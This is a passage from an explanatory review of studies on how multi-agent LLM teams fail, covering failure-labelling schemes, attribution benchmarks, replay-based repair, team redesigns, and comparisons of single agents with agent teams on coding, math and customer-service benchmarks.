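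Some of the collapse labels came from translation errors in the test. The Bengali and Chinese versions of one group of problems lacked a clause needed to reach the reference answer. The models solved the problems as translated, but the judge labeled their answers as reasoning failures.

### Errors in successful runs

A team might deliver a working program even though its programmer agent repeated a step, so perfect agreement among annotators that the step was repeated wouldn't show that the repetition caused a failure. Cemri and colleagues therefore compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, without telling the judge which were which.

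They published the results as percentages, but the number of runs behind them is easy to infer. ChatDev's figures are all multiples of 10% for successful runs and 5% for failed ones, which fits 10 successes and 20 failures. MetaGPT's figures fit 12 successes and 18 failures. Both add up to 30, the size of the first batch of runs for each system, and 10 successes out of 30 matches ChatDev's reported success rate. On that basis, the judge marked these numbers of runs:

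| Failure mode | ChatDev, 10 successes | ChatDev, 20 failures | MetaGPT, 12 successes | MetaGPT, 18 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeyed task specification | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Step repetition | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Withheld information | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Missing or incomplete check | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Incorrect check | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The judge marked only slightly more failures in failed runs than in successful ones, with averages of 1.3 and 1.0 per run across all 14 modes.

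Cemri and colleagues call some failures more "fatal" than others, such as withholding information and not knowing when to stop, because these appeared almost exclusively in failed runs. The evidence for withheld information seems to be one ChatDev run and one MetaGPT run. Since 38 of the 60 runs failed, any two runs chosen at random would both be failures about 40% of the time. Four runs, the number that didn't stop properly, would all be failures about 15% of the time. Lost history, conversation resets and premature termination have the same counts as withheld information, so there is as much evidence that they are fatal.

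MetaGPT disobeyed the task specification in four of its 12 successful runs and three of its 18 failed ones. Disobeying the specification surely doesn't help a system succeed, so the higher rate among successful runs is probably noise from the small sample.

The checking failures in successful runs are easier to explain. A tester that never runs the program does no harm if the programmer has made no mistakes, but the same omission can make a run fail when there is a mistake to catch. An annotator would give both runs the same label, although the missing check contributed to a failure in only one.

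*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* makes a much larger comparison, between 2,277 failed debates and 500 from the same six datasets that went beyond the first round and ended with the right answer. Pitre and colleagues weighted the failed debates to give both groups the same mix of tasks. They found at least one error in 91.2% of the successful debates, which averaged 2.4 errors each.

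| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reasoning error | 35% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Any error with tools or evidence | 39% | 38% | 1.0 |
| Any consensus failure | 51% | 93% | 1.8 |
| Any recovery failure | 37% | 94% | 2.6 |
| Any coordination failure | 14% | 53% | 3.6 |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% | 3.5 |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% | 7.5 |

Pitre and colleagues conclude that success depends on whether agents recover from their mistakes rather than whether they make them. If the figures are right, groups that failed made no more reasoning errors than groups that succeeded, which is good evidence for the interaction explanation.

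However, the researchers labelled the two groups with different prompts. For the successful debates, the model wasn't told the outcome and was asked to list the errors, if any, that it could support with quotations. For the failed debates, the prompt assumed something had gone wrong. A model that knows a group reached the wrong answer may be quicker to call its agreement premature. The prompts did affect one category. Communication errors were found in 34.6% of the successful debates but only 18.4% of the failed ones, which Pitre and colleagues attribute to minor problems that the model reported only under the first prompt. They advise interpreting only large gaps.

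The largest gap is for persistent wrong framing. This gap also follows partly from how the label is defined, since a group that keeps misreading a question after a correction will usually answer the question incorrectly.

The same paper contains a fairer test, which uses the 304 debates that trained the early-warning program. The researchers paired each correct debate with an incorrect one on the same question, then had a model label both with the same instructions, without showing it the outcome. The model found premature consensus in 134 debates, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect ones. The 136 debates in which the group failed to resolve a disagreement properly were also split almost evenly.

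The two comparisons used different models and somewhat different definitions, and nearly all the paired debates lasted at least three rounds. Still, the fairer comparison gives little reason to think that groups fail because they agree too early. Groups that agree early are often right. Some of the 3.5-fold difference probably came from the prompts, and some from harder questions in the failed group.

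### The step that settled the outcome

Comparing groups of runs can't show what went wrong in a particular run. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent teams, points out that a small error, such as an invented fact, can spread through later exchanges until its origin is hard to see. Researchers who study failure attribution try to trace a failure back to the responsible agent and step.

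Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the problem a formal definition. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and suppose that agent i makes a mistake at step t. Now imagine a second run, τ(i,t), in which everything before step t stays the same, the agent acts correctly at step t, and the later steps change accordingly. The mistake is a decisive error if

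Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

In other words, the original run failed and the corrected run would have succeeded. If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts.

Zhang and colleagues specify that the steps after the corrected mistake are adjusted "to ensure correctness", so the imagined team makes no further mistakes. This is a weakness because, read literally, the definition implies that correcting almost any early mistake would save the run, even one that the real team soon fixed. In practice, their annotators looked for the most serious mistake, which is a more sensible criterion but also more subjective.

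Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failures by 127 systems. An algorithm had generated most of the systems, and one was Magentic-One. The tasks were questions that required web searches, files or other tools. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until everyone agreed.

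The researchers then tested whether models could identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. In one method, a model read the whole trace and named both. In another, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first step it judged to be a decisive mistake. In the third, it repeatedly chose the half of the trace it judged to contain the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. On the Magentic-One traces, the best method found the right step only 8.77% of the time.

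Part of the difficulty was that Who&When's logs record what each agent wrote but omit its inputs, such as its prompt and the messages it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that a developer couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from those logs. They therefore built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs with complete inputs, tool logs and software that can run each system again. Two of its three systems are teams of agents, and the third is a single agent with separate modules for planning and using tools.

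The table gives results for a method in which an agent searches the trace for the error. In each case, the agent had the correct answer to the original task.

| Information available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full record, with the chance to rerun parts of it | 66.7% | 33.3% |

When given only outputs, the method found the step about as often as the best method had on Who&When. The two sets of traces differ, but the similar accuracy suggests that much of the progress since 2025 has come from better records. When the method had the full record but not the correct answer to the task, its accuracy fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step.

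Even in the best result, the tool picks the wrong step two times out of three. The models that did relatively well, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are now old, so current ones may do better. The human labels are also imperfect. Before the TraceElephant annotators discussed their differences, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. When people disagree about the step, a model that doesn't match their final choice isn't necessarily wrong.

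### One decisive error or several

In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) try to make the choice more precise. Their annotators marked every failure in a run, then chose as the critical failure the earliest one from which the run never recovered. They gave it one of nine categories, such as misreading a tool's output or inventing information.

This can lead to a different diagnosis from the one in Who&When. In one Magentic-One run, the Who&When label marks a failure that the lead agent soon got around by giving the work to its file agent instead of its web agent. The run was recoverable until an agent later invented a file or path. Barke and colleagues chose that later error, which is more useful to fix because the agents had already dealt with the first problem.

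Their annotators agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.89 on 30 runs, but many of the runs had few failures to choose from. The benchmark includes 42 runs of Flash, a system for handling incidents in cloud services, with a median length of three steps and 55 failures in total. Choosing the critical failure is much harder in the 44 Magentic-One runs, which had 295 failures, or almost seven per run.

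In a fifth of those Magentic-One runs, the critical failure was a safety policy or access restriction that blocked the agent. A builder who studied only the agents' messages to each other could easily blame the agents when a website had blocked them.

Barke and colleagues also built a tool, AgentRx, that looks for the critical failure automatically. It turns tool documentation, company policies and earlier results into checks for each step. For example, if a shopping agent reports that 11 T-shirt options are available, AgentRx counts the options in the product lookup result, finds a different number and records the discrepancy as a violation. A judge model then uses all the recorded violations to select the critical step. AgentRx found the right step 75% more often, on average, than earlier methods. This is a relative improvement, such as a rise from 20% to 35%. A person can also check the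 evidence for each diagnosis.

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) object to the search for a single decisive step. A team of agents can often solve a task in several valid ways, and where it went wrong depends on which one the analyst has in mind. Suppose an agent starts by writing code when it could have searched the web. One analyst may consider that the decisive mistake, while another may accept the approach and blame a later bug in the code.

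To study this, In and colleagues asked three experts to independently label every step in 289 failed runs, explain each failure and describe what the agent should have done. In up to about 60% of cases, the experts disagreed about which step caused the failure. The researchers kept these disagreements and ranked the steps by how many experts considered them wrong, so a builder can start with the steps that all three identified.

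The four studies would probably divide the blame for the failed AppWorld login differently, although the facts of the run are not in dispute:

| Study | What counts as decisive | Likely choice in the AppWorld run |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The earliest mistake whose correction would save the run | The supervisor tells the phone agent to use the e-mail address |
| Chen and colleagues | The point at which failure becomes inevitable, including a missed chance by an agent responsible for catching the error | The phone agent reads the rule and doesn't raise the problem |
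| Barke and colleagues | The earliest failure from which the run never recovers | The supervisor's instruction, since the team never gets past it |
| In and colleagues | Any step that an expert can justify | Both of these, and perhaps the supervisor's failure to ask about the format |

The second choice is debatable even under its own definition, because one message after the first rejected login could still have saved the run. Failure wasn't strictly inevitable until the attempts ran out.

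In and colleagues also claim that the low scores on Who&When reflect its single-answer format more than the models' abilities. They found that models sampled several times identified many of the steps that experts had chosen, with similar reasons. The claim is plausible, but allowing several answers also makes the task easier. On a trace of ten steps, a random guess has a 10% chance of being right if one step counts as correct and a 30% chance if three do. The match between the models' reasons and the experts' is therefore better evidence for the claim than the match between their steps.

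The choice of a single decisive error is partly a convention. The definition by Zhang and colleagues allows several mistakes to qualify and picks the earliest only to break the tie. When two experts name different steps, both may have found valid causes, or one may have misread the trace. Correcting each step separately would be one way to test both diagnoses.

### Whether a diagnosis can repair the run

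To test whether a supposed error caused a failure, researchers can correct it and run the team again. A success could be due to the correction or to chance, because language models vary from one run to the next. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Repair or Resample?*.

They ran 200 web tasks on each of three systems, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, and collected 536 failures. CrewAI is a framework that gives agents specialised roles and passes work between them. All the experiments used the model DeepSeek V4 Flash at temperature zero, a setting supposed to make its answers as predictable as possible.

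Rerunning a task unchanged reproduced the original failure 68% of the time, and all three reruns reproduced it in only 41% of cases. So a builder who changes a prompt and sees the failure disappear can't assume the change fixed it. The new run may have taken different steps and failed for another reason, or never reached the step where the original failure began.

Luan and colleagues built SymTrace to keep the earlier part of a run fixed while testing a correction. As a team works, SymTrace records each request to a model or tool and the result. To test a correction, it restarts the team and supplies the recorded results as long as the requests match. At the chosen step, it adds the correction and lets the models and tools run normally from there.

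Without a correction, this kind of replay reproduced the original failure 81% of the time, and did so on all three attempts in 52% of cases. Replay is more reliable than starting again, but the steps after the replayed part can still vary.

Three human annotators also labelled the failures with four broad categories taken from the most common MAST patterns. They agreed less than the MAST annotators had, with a kappa of 0.62 for the main category (using a version of kappa for more than two annotators). They agreed better on the step, and all three picked exactly the same one in 74% of the runs.

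Each category suggests a type of correction. If an agent has broken a constraint, the correction is to point out the constraint and the conflicting action and ask for an alternative that complies. If a team is repeating itself, the correction is to show it what it has repeated and which goal is unfinished, and ask for an action that makes progress. If a plan and an action don't match, the correction is to ask for a decision that resolves the mismatch.

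Making one such correction at a suspicious step repaired 108 of the 536 failures (20.15%). The researchers compared this with three methods that restart the whole task: a plain rerun, a rerun after the team reflected on its failed answer, and a rerun with advice from a critic agent. The best of these repaired 37 failures (6.90%), even with up to three attempts.

Repair guided by a diagnosis, with categories taken from MAST, clearly beat rerunning. This is the best evidence so far that such labels can help a builder fix a run. But the comparison doesn't isolate the label's effect, because the guided method also kept the useful work done before the error and pointed the model to a particular step. A hint to "try something else" at the same step might have fixed some of the same runs. To measure the value of the diagnosis itself, a researcher has to compare the correction with no advice and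 with plausible but wrong advice, resuming from the same step each time.

The repair also failed four times out of five. The diagnosis may have been wrong in some of those runs, but the model may also have not followed good advice, made another mistake later or lacked the ability to do the task. A failed repair is therefore weak evidence that a label is wrong. The result comes from one model on web tasks, and a stronger model might use the advice better or need less of it.

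A builder could replay the AppWorld login run to the point where the phone agent has just read the documentation, then tell the agent to report the username format. If runs resumed from that point logged in much more often with the instruction than without it, the builder would have good evidence that the agent's silence caused the failure. The experiment still wouldn't decide between the four explanations, because each suggests a remedy that might have prevented the silence.

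A label by itself shows only that an annotator saw a certain kind of event in a trace, which makes the event worth investigating. Pitre and colleagues therefore recommend using their labels as evidence for debugging and warn against treating them as definitive explanations of a failure.

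## Changing the team while keeping the model

Correcting a single step can show what went wrong in one run, but builders usually want to know whether a different team would fail less often. To test this, researchers keep the same model, change the team's prompts, roles or connections, and count the successes again. If bad design causes most failures, a better design should prevent a large share of them. The most drastic redesign replaces the team with a single agent.

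### Two repairs to ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues tested two repairs to ChatDev on 32 programming tasks, ranging from a body-mass calculator to a two-player chess game. They kept GPT-4o as the model.

One repair was to rewrite the role prompts. In the original team, the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion before the CEO had dealt with all the user's requirements. The new prompts specified whom most of the agents reported to and gave the CEO authority to make final decisions and end conversations.

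The other repair let work go back to an earlier phase, whereas ChatDev normally goes through its phases once, from design to testing. The run ended only when the CTO confirmed that the team had dealt with every review, or when it reached a maximum number of rounds.

The researchers also ran all three versions on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems from OpenAI. They published percentages, which correspond to these numbers of tasks:

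| Version of ChatDev | Solved, out of 32 | Share | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| Stricter roles | 11 | 34.4% | 90.3% |
| Review loop | 13 | 40.6% | 91.5% |

The loop cut failures by about a fifth on both sets of tasks, from 24 to 19 on the 32 tasks and from 10.4% to 8.5% on HumanEval.

Five extra tasks could still be luck. All three versions attempted the same tasks, so only the tasks whose result changed are evidence of a difference. If the loop made no real difference, each change was as likely to be a loss as a gain. The totals don't show how many previously solved tasks the new version failed. In the best case, it failed none of them and gained five, and all five changes would go the same way by chance 6% of the time. If it lost two tasks and gained seven, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 18% of the time. For the stricter roles, the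 best case is three gains and no losses, and all three changes would go the same way by chance a quarter of the time.

So neither result on the 32 tasks is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The improvement on HumanEval makes a real effect more likely, but a builder who copies the loop can't count on gaining 15.6 points.

It's also unclear which change produced the gains. In the main text, Cemri and colleagues credit the 15.6-point gain to a new step that verifies the program against the task's high-level objective. Their appendix instead describes the loop and the CTO's approval. The approval may be the verification step they mean, but the loop also gives the team extra rounds to revise its code. ChatDev might have improved as much with the same number of extra rounds and no approval from the CTO.

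The gain from stricter roles is open to a similar doubt. Cemri and colleagues attribute the 9.4 points to better role specifications alone, but they also told the tester to check edge cases and not to settle for "generic and superficial cases". That instruction may account for more of the three extra tasks than the clearer chain of command does.

Even with the loop, ChatDev failed 19 of the 32 tasks. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that the improvements aren't substantial and conclude that builders need to make deeper changes, such as stronger verification and better memory. They may be right, but someone who blames the model could attribute the same failures to GPT-4o not being good enough at programming, regardless of which agent approved the code.

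### New prompts and roles for a mathematics team

The AG2 results are more reliable because Cemri and colleagues repeated each test six times on 200 exercises from GSM-Plus, a set of school math problems altered to be trickier. In the original setup, an assistant solves the problem while a partner runs the assistant's Python code and tells it to continue.

The researchers first gave the assistant's prompt a clearer structure and a section on verifying the answer. They then tried a team with three new roles. A problem solver reasoned without tools, a coder wrote and ran Python, and a verifier compared their answers. Only the verifier could end the conversation.

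| Version of AG2 | Accuracy with GPT-4 | Accuracy with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Better prompt | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| New roles | 85.50% | 88.83% |

The better prompt raised the number of exercises solved by about ten out of 200 with either model. The new roles raised it by almost as much with GPT-4o, but by only 1.5 on average with GPT-4. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 40% of the time (p = 0.4).

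With GPT-4o, the gain from each change had a p-value of 0.03. If the researchers compared the versions one repetition at a time, that is the lowest value six repetitions can give (six coin tosses all land the same way in 2 of 64 cases), so each new version must have beaten the original every time. The gains are therefore probably real, at least on these 200 exercises. The new roles helped one model much more than the other.

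Part of the improvement may have little to do with verification or roles, though. Some of the exercises leave out information needed to solve them. In one run that Cemri and colleagues print, the assistant correctly says that a problem about gift ribbon can't be solved without more data, and its partner keeps telling it to continue. The better prompt and the new verifier's prompt both include an instruction to answer "None" in such cases, which the original prompt doesn't mention. If these exercises account for many of the extra ten, the repair mostly filled a gap in the instructions. That gap was a design fault, but it would also have affected a single agent with the same prompt.

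AG2 also shows that fewer failure labels don't always mean more correct answers. The judge model marked fewer MAST failures after each change, and Cemri and colleagues conclude that rearranging the agents works better than rewriting prompts in both ChatDev and AG2. Yet with GPT-4, AG2 was 4.25 points more accurate with the better prompt than with the new roles, and with GPT-4o it was slightly more accurate. A builder who chose between these two versions by counting labels could easily have picked the less accurate one.

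### Two software companies on one model

Cemri and colleagues compared two complete designs, ChatDev and MetaGPT, both running on GPT-4o. MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer design and inter-agent failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures.

These differences are large for two teams with the same model and tasks, so a team's design clearly affects which failures occur. Cemri and colleagues suggest that the standard procedures in MetaGPT's prompts keep its agents working as intended. A builder might want to combine these procedures with ChatDev's testing phase, but the researchers didn't test whether the combination would keep both advantages.

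However, the comparison doesn't show which team wrote better programs, because the judge model marked failures in these 200 runs but nobody checked whether the programs worked. In the earlier batches of 30 runs that people checked, ChatDev apparently succeeded in 10 and MetaGPT in 12, a small difference given how much their failure labels differed.

ChatDev and MetaGPT also differ in their prompts, roles, message routing and amount of testing, so a builder can't tell from their results which of these features to change.

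### Evidence, team size, supervisors and roles

Researchers have to vary such features one at a time to separate their effects. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre and colleagues did this for debating groups by comparing pairs of set-ups that differed in a single respect. Both set-ups in a pair answered the same questions, so neither could benefit from an easier set. They made 252 such tests. About 13 would fall below the 5% significance threshold by chance alone, so they used a stricter standard.

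Access to evidence made by far the largest difference. HotpotQA and MuSiQue contain questions that require facts from several documents, such as the birthplace of a film's director. Groups failed 74.6% of the time when they had to answer from memory and 36.4% of the time when they had the documents. The reduction was likely between 33 and 44 percentage points.

Changes to the organisation did much less:

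- **Team size.** Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. On medical questions without tools, accuracy was 65% with three agents and 65% with seven. Reasoning errors became less common, but groups more often failed to recover after an agent answered "unknown", and more often overruled a correct minority.
- **A supervisor.** In some groups, a supervisor questioned the agents, guided them and made the final decision if necessary. These groups switched back and forth between answers less often, but they did not fail significantly less often.
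- **Roles.** Assigned roles had no detectable effect. On the ethics questions, some agents argued from moral duties and others from consequences. Across four sets of models, accuracy averaged 61.5% with these roles and 61.5% without them.

None of the three significantly changed how often agents agreed too early, stuck to a wrong reading of the question or ignored corrections. These are among the most common errors in failed debates, so the result is evidence that builders can't remove them by adding agents or giving them job titles.

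However, the comparison of team sizes doesn't keep the models fixed. The usual team of three ran on Llama 3.2, Mistral and Llama 3.3, and the team of seven added four more models, including GPT-OSS-120B. Somewhat surprisingly, the extra agents didn't help more, but better models could have improved the results while the larger team size worsened them.

Some of the groups tested on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, used the same model for every agent. Going from three agents to five raised accuracy from 71% to 74% with a GPT model and from 61% to 68% with Llama 70B, but lowered it from 64% to 61% with Qwen. Each set-up was tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

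Because there were so few questions, a change may also help a little even if its effect isn't statistically significant. Some of these tests could have missed a gain as small as the five points from the better prompt in AG2, but they would probably have detected one as large as the gain from evidence.

Pitre and colleagues' comparison of teams running on one model with mixed teams deserves no weight, because the two kinds of team answered different questions. In their appendix, the researchers give this as the reason for not comparing them. They nevertheless observe that the single-model teams had more recovery failures and suggest, plausibly, that copies of the same model share blind spots.

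### Whether access to evidence is part of the design

The reduction from 74.6% to 36.4% mostly shows that these models don't know the answers from memory. It is a success for team design in a broad sense, because the builder decides which documents the agents can read. But a single agent would also answer more questions correctly with the documents. Pitre and colleagues did not include a single agent for comparison, so their result doesn't show how much of the gain depends on having a team.

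*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* proposes treating information and coordination as separate layers. Under that division, giving every agent documents changes only the information. The debate results then suggest that information matters a great deal and coordination much less, at least for groups that answer questions.

The two are harder to separate when only some of the agents have the documents. Pitre and colleagues also ran groups like this, in which an "evidence reader" could consult the documents and agents without access had to rely on what the others told them. Each row of the table averages the published accuracy over the same four sets of models.

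| Who had the documents | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 35.5% | 15.3% |
| Some agents, with assigned roles | 72.3% | 40.5% |
| Every agent | 76.3% | 51.0% |

Accuracy on MuSiQue more than doubles between the top two rows, but most of that gain must come from the documents rather than the assigned roles, because groups with documents and no special roles did even better.

In the bottom two rows, accuracy on MuSiQue was about ten points lower when the evidence had to pass through messages than when every agent could read it. The roles may explain some of this gap, but it is also consistent with evidence readers sometimes failing to pass on what mattered, as the phone agent did in AppWorld. In the groups of seven, the gap shrank to two points on MuSiQue and disappeared on HotpotQA, perhaps because more of the agents could read the documents.

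More documents don't help with every kind of question, either. On medical questions, groups with textbook searches and assigned roles got 64% right, about the same as groups with neither. Those questions may depend more on reasoning about a case than on finding a missing fact. So a builder should first check whether the agents lack information, and only then whether they lack a way to share it.

### Connection patterns and kinds of failure

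If organisation affects the kind of failure more than the number of failures, how the agents are connected might help predict what will go wrong. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a link in 851 of the MAST traces. It grouped the traces by how information travels between agents, then examined which failure modes were unusually common in each group.

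| Pattern | How information travels | System | Traces | Failures that Liu and colleagues associate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered | Each stage passes its results to the next | ChatDev | 256 | Withheld information, ignored input |
| Centralised | A lead agent exchanges messages with each of the others | Magentic-One | 165 | Premature termination, missing checks, incorrect checks |
| Shared pool | Agents write to a common record and read from it | MetaGPT | 430 | Unasked questions, derailment, reasoning-action mismatch |

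The explanations are plausible. A fact that one stage leaves out can't reach later stages. A lead agent judging everyone's work may misjudge some of it, and agents reading a long shared record may each understand it differently. The statistical link is also very strong. Its chi-squared value, which measures how far the counts depart from those expected if the categories were unrelated, is 409.9. Several labels can come from one trace, so the test somewhat overstates the evidence, but correcting for this would be unlikely to remove the link.

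But each pattern comes from only one system. All the layered traces are from ChatDev, and all the centralised ones are from Magentic-One. The tasks also differed, since Magentic-One answered questions using the web and files while the other two systems wrote programs. The test therefore shows that three systems fail in different ways, which Cemri and colleagues had already found. It doesn't show that ChatDev would fail like MetaGPT if its agents shared a common record.

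Some details don't fit well, either. Liu and colleagues associate mismatches between reasoning and action with the shared pool, but in Cemri and colleagues' runs on two open models, the judge marked that failure in 113 of 200 ChatDev runs and only 34 of 200 MetaGPT runs. Liu and colleagues also misdescribe some of MAST's labels. For example, they treat the label for unasked questions as one for broken specifications, so they explain a different failure from the one the annotators were marking.

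Liu and colleagues did build a collection that could settle the matter. It contains 408 runs from a single framework, LangGraph, with 102 for each of the three patterns above and for a fourth in which equal agents communicate without a leader. They report that the associations were "qualitatively consistent" in these runs but don't give the counts. They also deliberately introduced faults into most of the runs, so the failures may partly reflect which faults they chose. They mainly used the collection to test whether software could recognise the pattern from a trace, which it did 76.5% of the time.

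Knowing the pattern did help a judge model label failures. Liu and colleagues gave a small model the pattern, the usual rate of each failure under it, and a short description of what tends to go wrong. Its F1 score, averaged over MAST's 14 modes, rose from 0.173 to 0.350, close to the 0.372 that a much stronger model scored without this help.

But if every layered trace comes from ChatDev, telling the judge how layered teams usually fail amounts to telling it how ChatDev usually fails. In another collection, which has additional systems and deliberately introduced faults, the same help raised the small model's score only from 0.304 to 0.321. Builders can still use the method to label failures with a small model in a system they already know, but it helps them little in deciding how to connect the agents in a new one.

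### One agent in place of three

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) compared a team of agents with a single agent, both using the same model, on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. A separate model plays the customer. The system has to solve the customer's problem without breaking the company's written policy, and its score depends mainly on the final state of the company's database or the customer's phone.

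The single agent talked to the customer and used the company's tools. The team divided this work among three agents. An orchestrator planned the work and alone talked to the customer. Only a database agent had tools. A policy advisor answered the orchestrator's questions about the rules.

Yang and Shi tested six models. For each combination of model and company, each system attempted 50 tasks three times. In the 13 combinations that passed their basic technical checks, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 and about as well in one. The average loss in their main analysis was 28 percentage points. The table shows six of the 13 combinations.

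| Model and company | Single agent | Team | Team ran out of tokens | Team's success when it didn't run out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | 23% | 50% |
| GPT-5-nano, phone company | 32.7% | 19.3% | 15% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, phone company | 34.0% | 12.0% | 45% | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini, airline | 74.7% | 58.0% | 34% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, shop | 80.0% | 25.3% | 67% | 63% |
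| Gemini 3 Flash, phone company | 91.3% | 10.7% | 68% | 33% |

The researchers wanted to test a published rule of thumb that a team helps when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time. Only two combinations were clearly below that level, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at the phone company. These were the clearest cases where a team should have helped under the rule, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent.

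The one tie depends partly on which model plays the customer. When Yang and Shi used the benchmark's standard model to play the airline's customer, with GPT-5-nano as the agent model, the team beat the single agent by ten points. In that case, the choice of customer model mattered more than the choice between one agent and three.

All six models were small or built for speed, and several date from 2025. A stronger model might handle the coordination better, or it might need it even less.

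### Running out and doing nothing

A team's messages and extra plans use tokens, so Yang and Shi limited how many tokens the team could write in each conversation. They set the limit at four times the 75th percentile of the single agent's conversation lengths. The single agent had no limit, but none of its conversations in the calibration runs would have reached the team's limit. The team typically wrote three to six times as many tokens as the single agent and reached its limit in 15% to 68% of its conversations.

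The limit can't explain the whole loss. In 10 of the 13 combinations, the team's success rate in conversations it finished within the limit was still lower than the single agent's overall rate. This comparison should favour the team, because the conversations it finished were probably easier than those it didn't. Even if the conversations that hit the limit with Gemini 3 Flash at the phone company had succeeded at the single agent's rate of 91%, the team's overall success rate there would have risen only from 11% to about 73%.

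Yang and Shi also removed the limit for the three combinations in which the single agent did worst. In its best result without the limit, the team only matched the single agent and used 5.5 times as many tokens.

They also sorted the failures by what went wrong in the database. A wrongful change is one that the correct solution doesn't contain, such as a refund that the policy forbids. Inaction means that the system made no change when the solution required one. The planner and policy advisor didn't measurably prevent wrongful changes, which had been the best argument for using the team. Excluding one combination in which the model often produced unreadable plans, wrongful changes fell by only 0.7 percentage points. Inaction and running out of tokens became more common, as the team turned other kinds of failure into these two.

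The small reduction in wrongful changes could have occurred even if the advisor had been useless, because an agent that often stops before touching the database has fewer chances to make them.

The team's design may explain why they didn't fall. The policy advisor spoke only when the orchestrator asked, and it couldn't stop an order. Yang and Shi sketched a version of the advisor that could veto orders but didn't test it. So we can learn little from their result about teams in which a checker must approve every change.

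### A familiar gap between the agents

The team also had a serious fault similar to the one in the failed AppWorld login. Only the database agent could see the tool descriptions, so the orchestrator had to give orders without knowing which tools existed or what information they needed. Of the orchestrator's orders to change the database, the database agent carried out only 25% exactly as written. In another 13%, the orchestrator named a tool that didn't exist, and in 19% it used the wrong names for a tool's inputs. The system corrected both kinds of error. The database agent refused or diverted 41% of the orders and reported back.

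Before the study, Yang and Shi promised to repair the team and repeat the experiment if fewer than 90% of orders were carried out as written. Their repair was to show the orchestrator the tool descriptions. In a small trial with this change, the database agent carried out 13 of 18 orders as written (72%). They did not repeat the main experiment, which they report as a departure from their plan.

This result fits more than one of the four explanations of team failure. Yang and Shi may have tested a badly designed team, since a few lines of documentation removed much of the confusion. The division of work may also be to blame, because the single agent had the tools and the conversation in one record and never needed the documentation. Or the problem may be how the agents interacted, since the orchestrator could have asked which tools were available. To choose between these explanations, researchers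 would have to run the repaired team on all the tasks and see how much of the 28-point loss remains.

### When the budget is equal

Some comparisons favour teams only because several agents do more work than one. A fair test gives both sides the same budget. Yang and Shi describe several earlier studies that tried to do this. When Tran and Kiela gave both sides the same number of tokens for reasoning, a single agent came first or tied at every budget except the smallest. In a study by Wang and colleagues, asking one model several times and taking the most common answer often beat debate when both methods had the same number of tokens.

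*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* reports a similar result for teams designed by software. According to Yang and Shi's summary, these teams mostly did worse than one model that answered five times, although they cost up to ten times as much. The exception was a set of very hard mathematics questions. But with GPT-5, the paper's expert-designed team far outperformed a single model on problems the researchers had written to suit the team. Teams can therefore win by a wide margin when the work splits into separate parts and the design matches the split.

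A team can also help when one agent does the whole job and another checks it. Yang and Shi cite experiments by Kang and colleagues in which one agent handled the airline's customers and a second model verified its actions against the conversation. The verifier raised the share of tasks solved in all four attempts by 6 to 12 percentage points. Kang and colleagues didn't give the systems with and without the verifier equal computing budgets, so extra computation may explain some of the gain. Still, their agent kept the customer, the tools and the plan in a single record, whereas Yang and Shi's team of agents split them across three records.

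## Changing the model while keeping the team

A builder can also keep the team as it is and give every agent a better model. Most kinds of failure should then become rarer if weak models cause most failures, whereas many should persist if bad design is the cause. Both happen, and the same change of model can nearly eliminate a failure in one team while leaving it just as common in another.

### Two models in two software companies

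Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on two open coding models, with 100 runs for each of the four combinations. CodeLlama-7b dates from 2023, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B came out a year later and is more than four times as large. The table shows the totals of the judge model's marks.

| Labels in 100 runs | ChatDev, CodeLlama | ChatDev, Qwen | Change | MetaGPT, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, Qwen | Change |
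|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 361 | 230 | −36% | 304 | 51 | −83% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 279 | 34 | −88% | 139 | 32 | −77% |
| Task verification | 161 | 29 | −82% | 137 | 130 | −5% |
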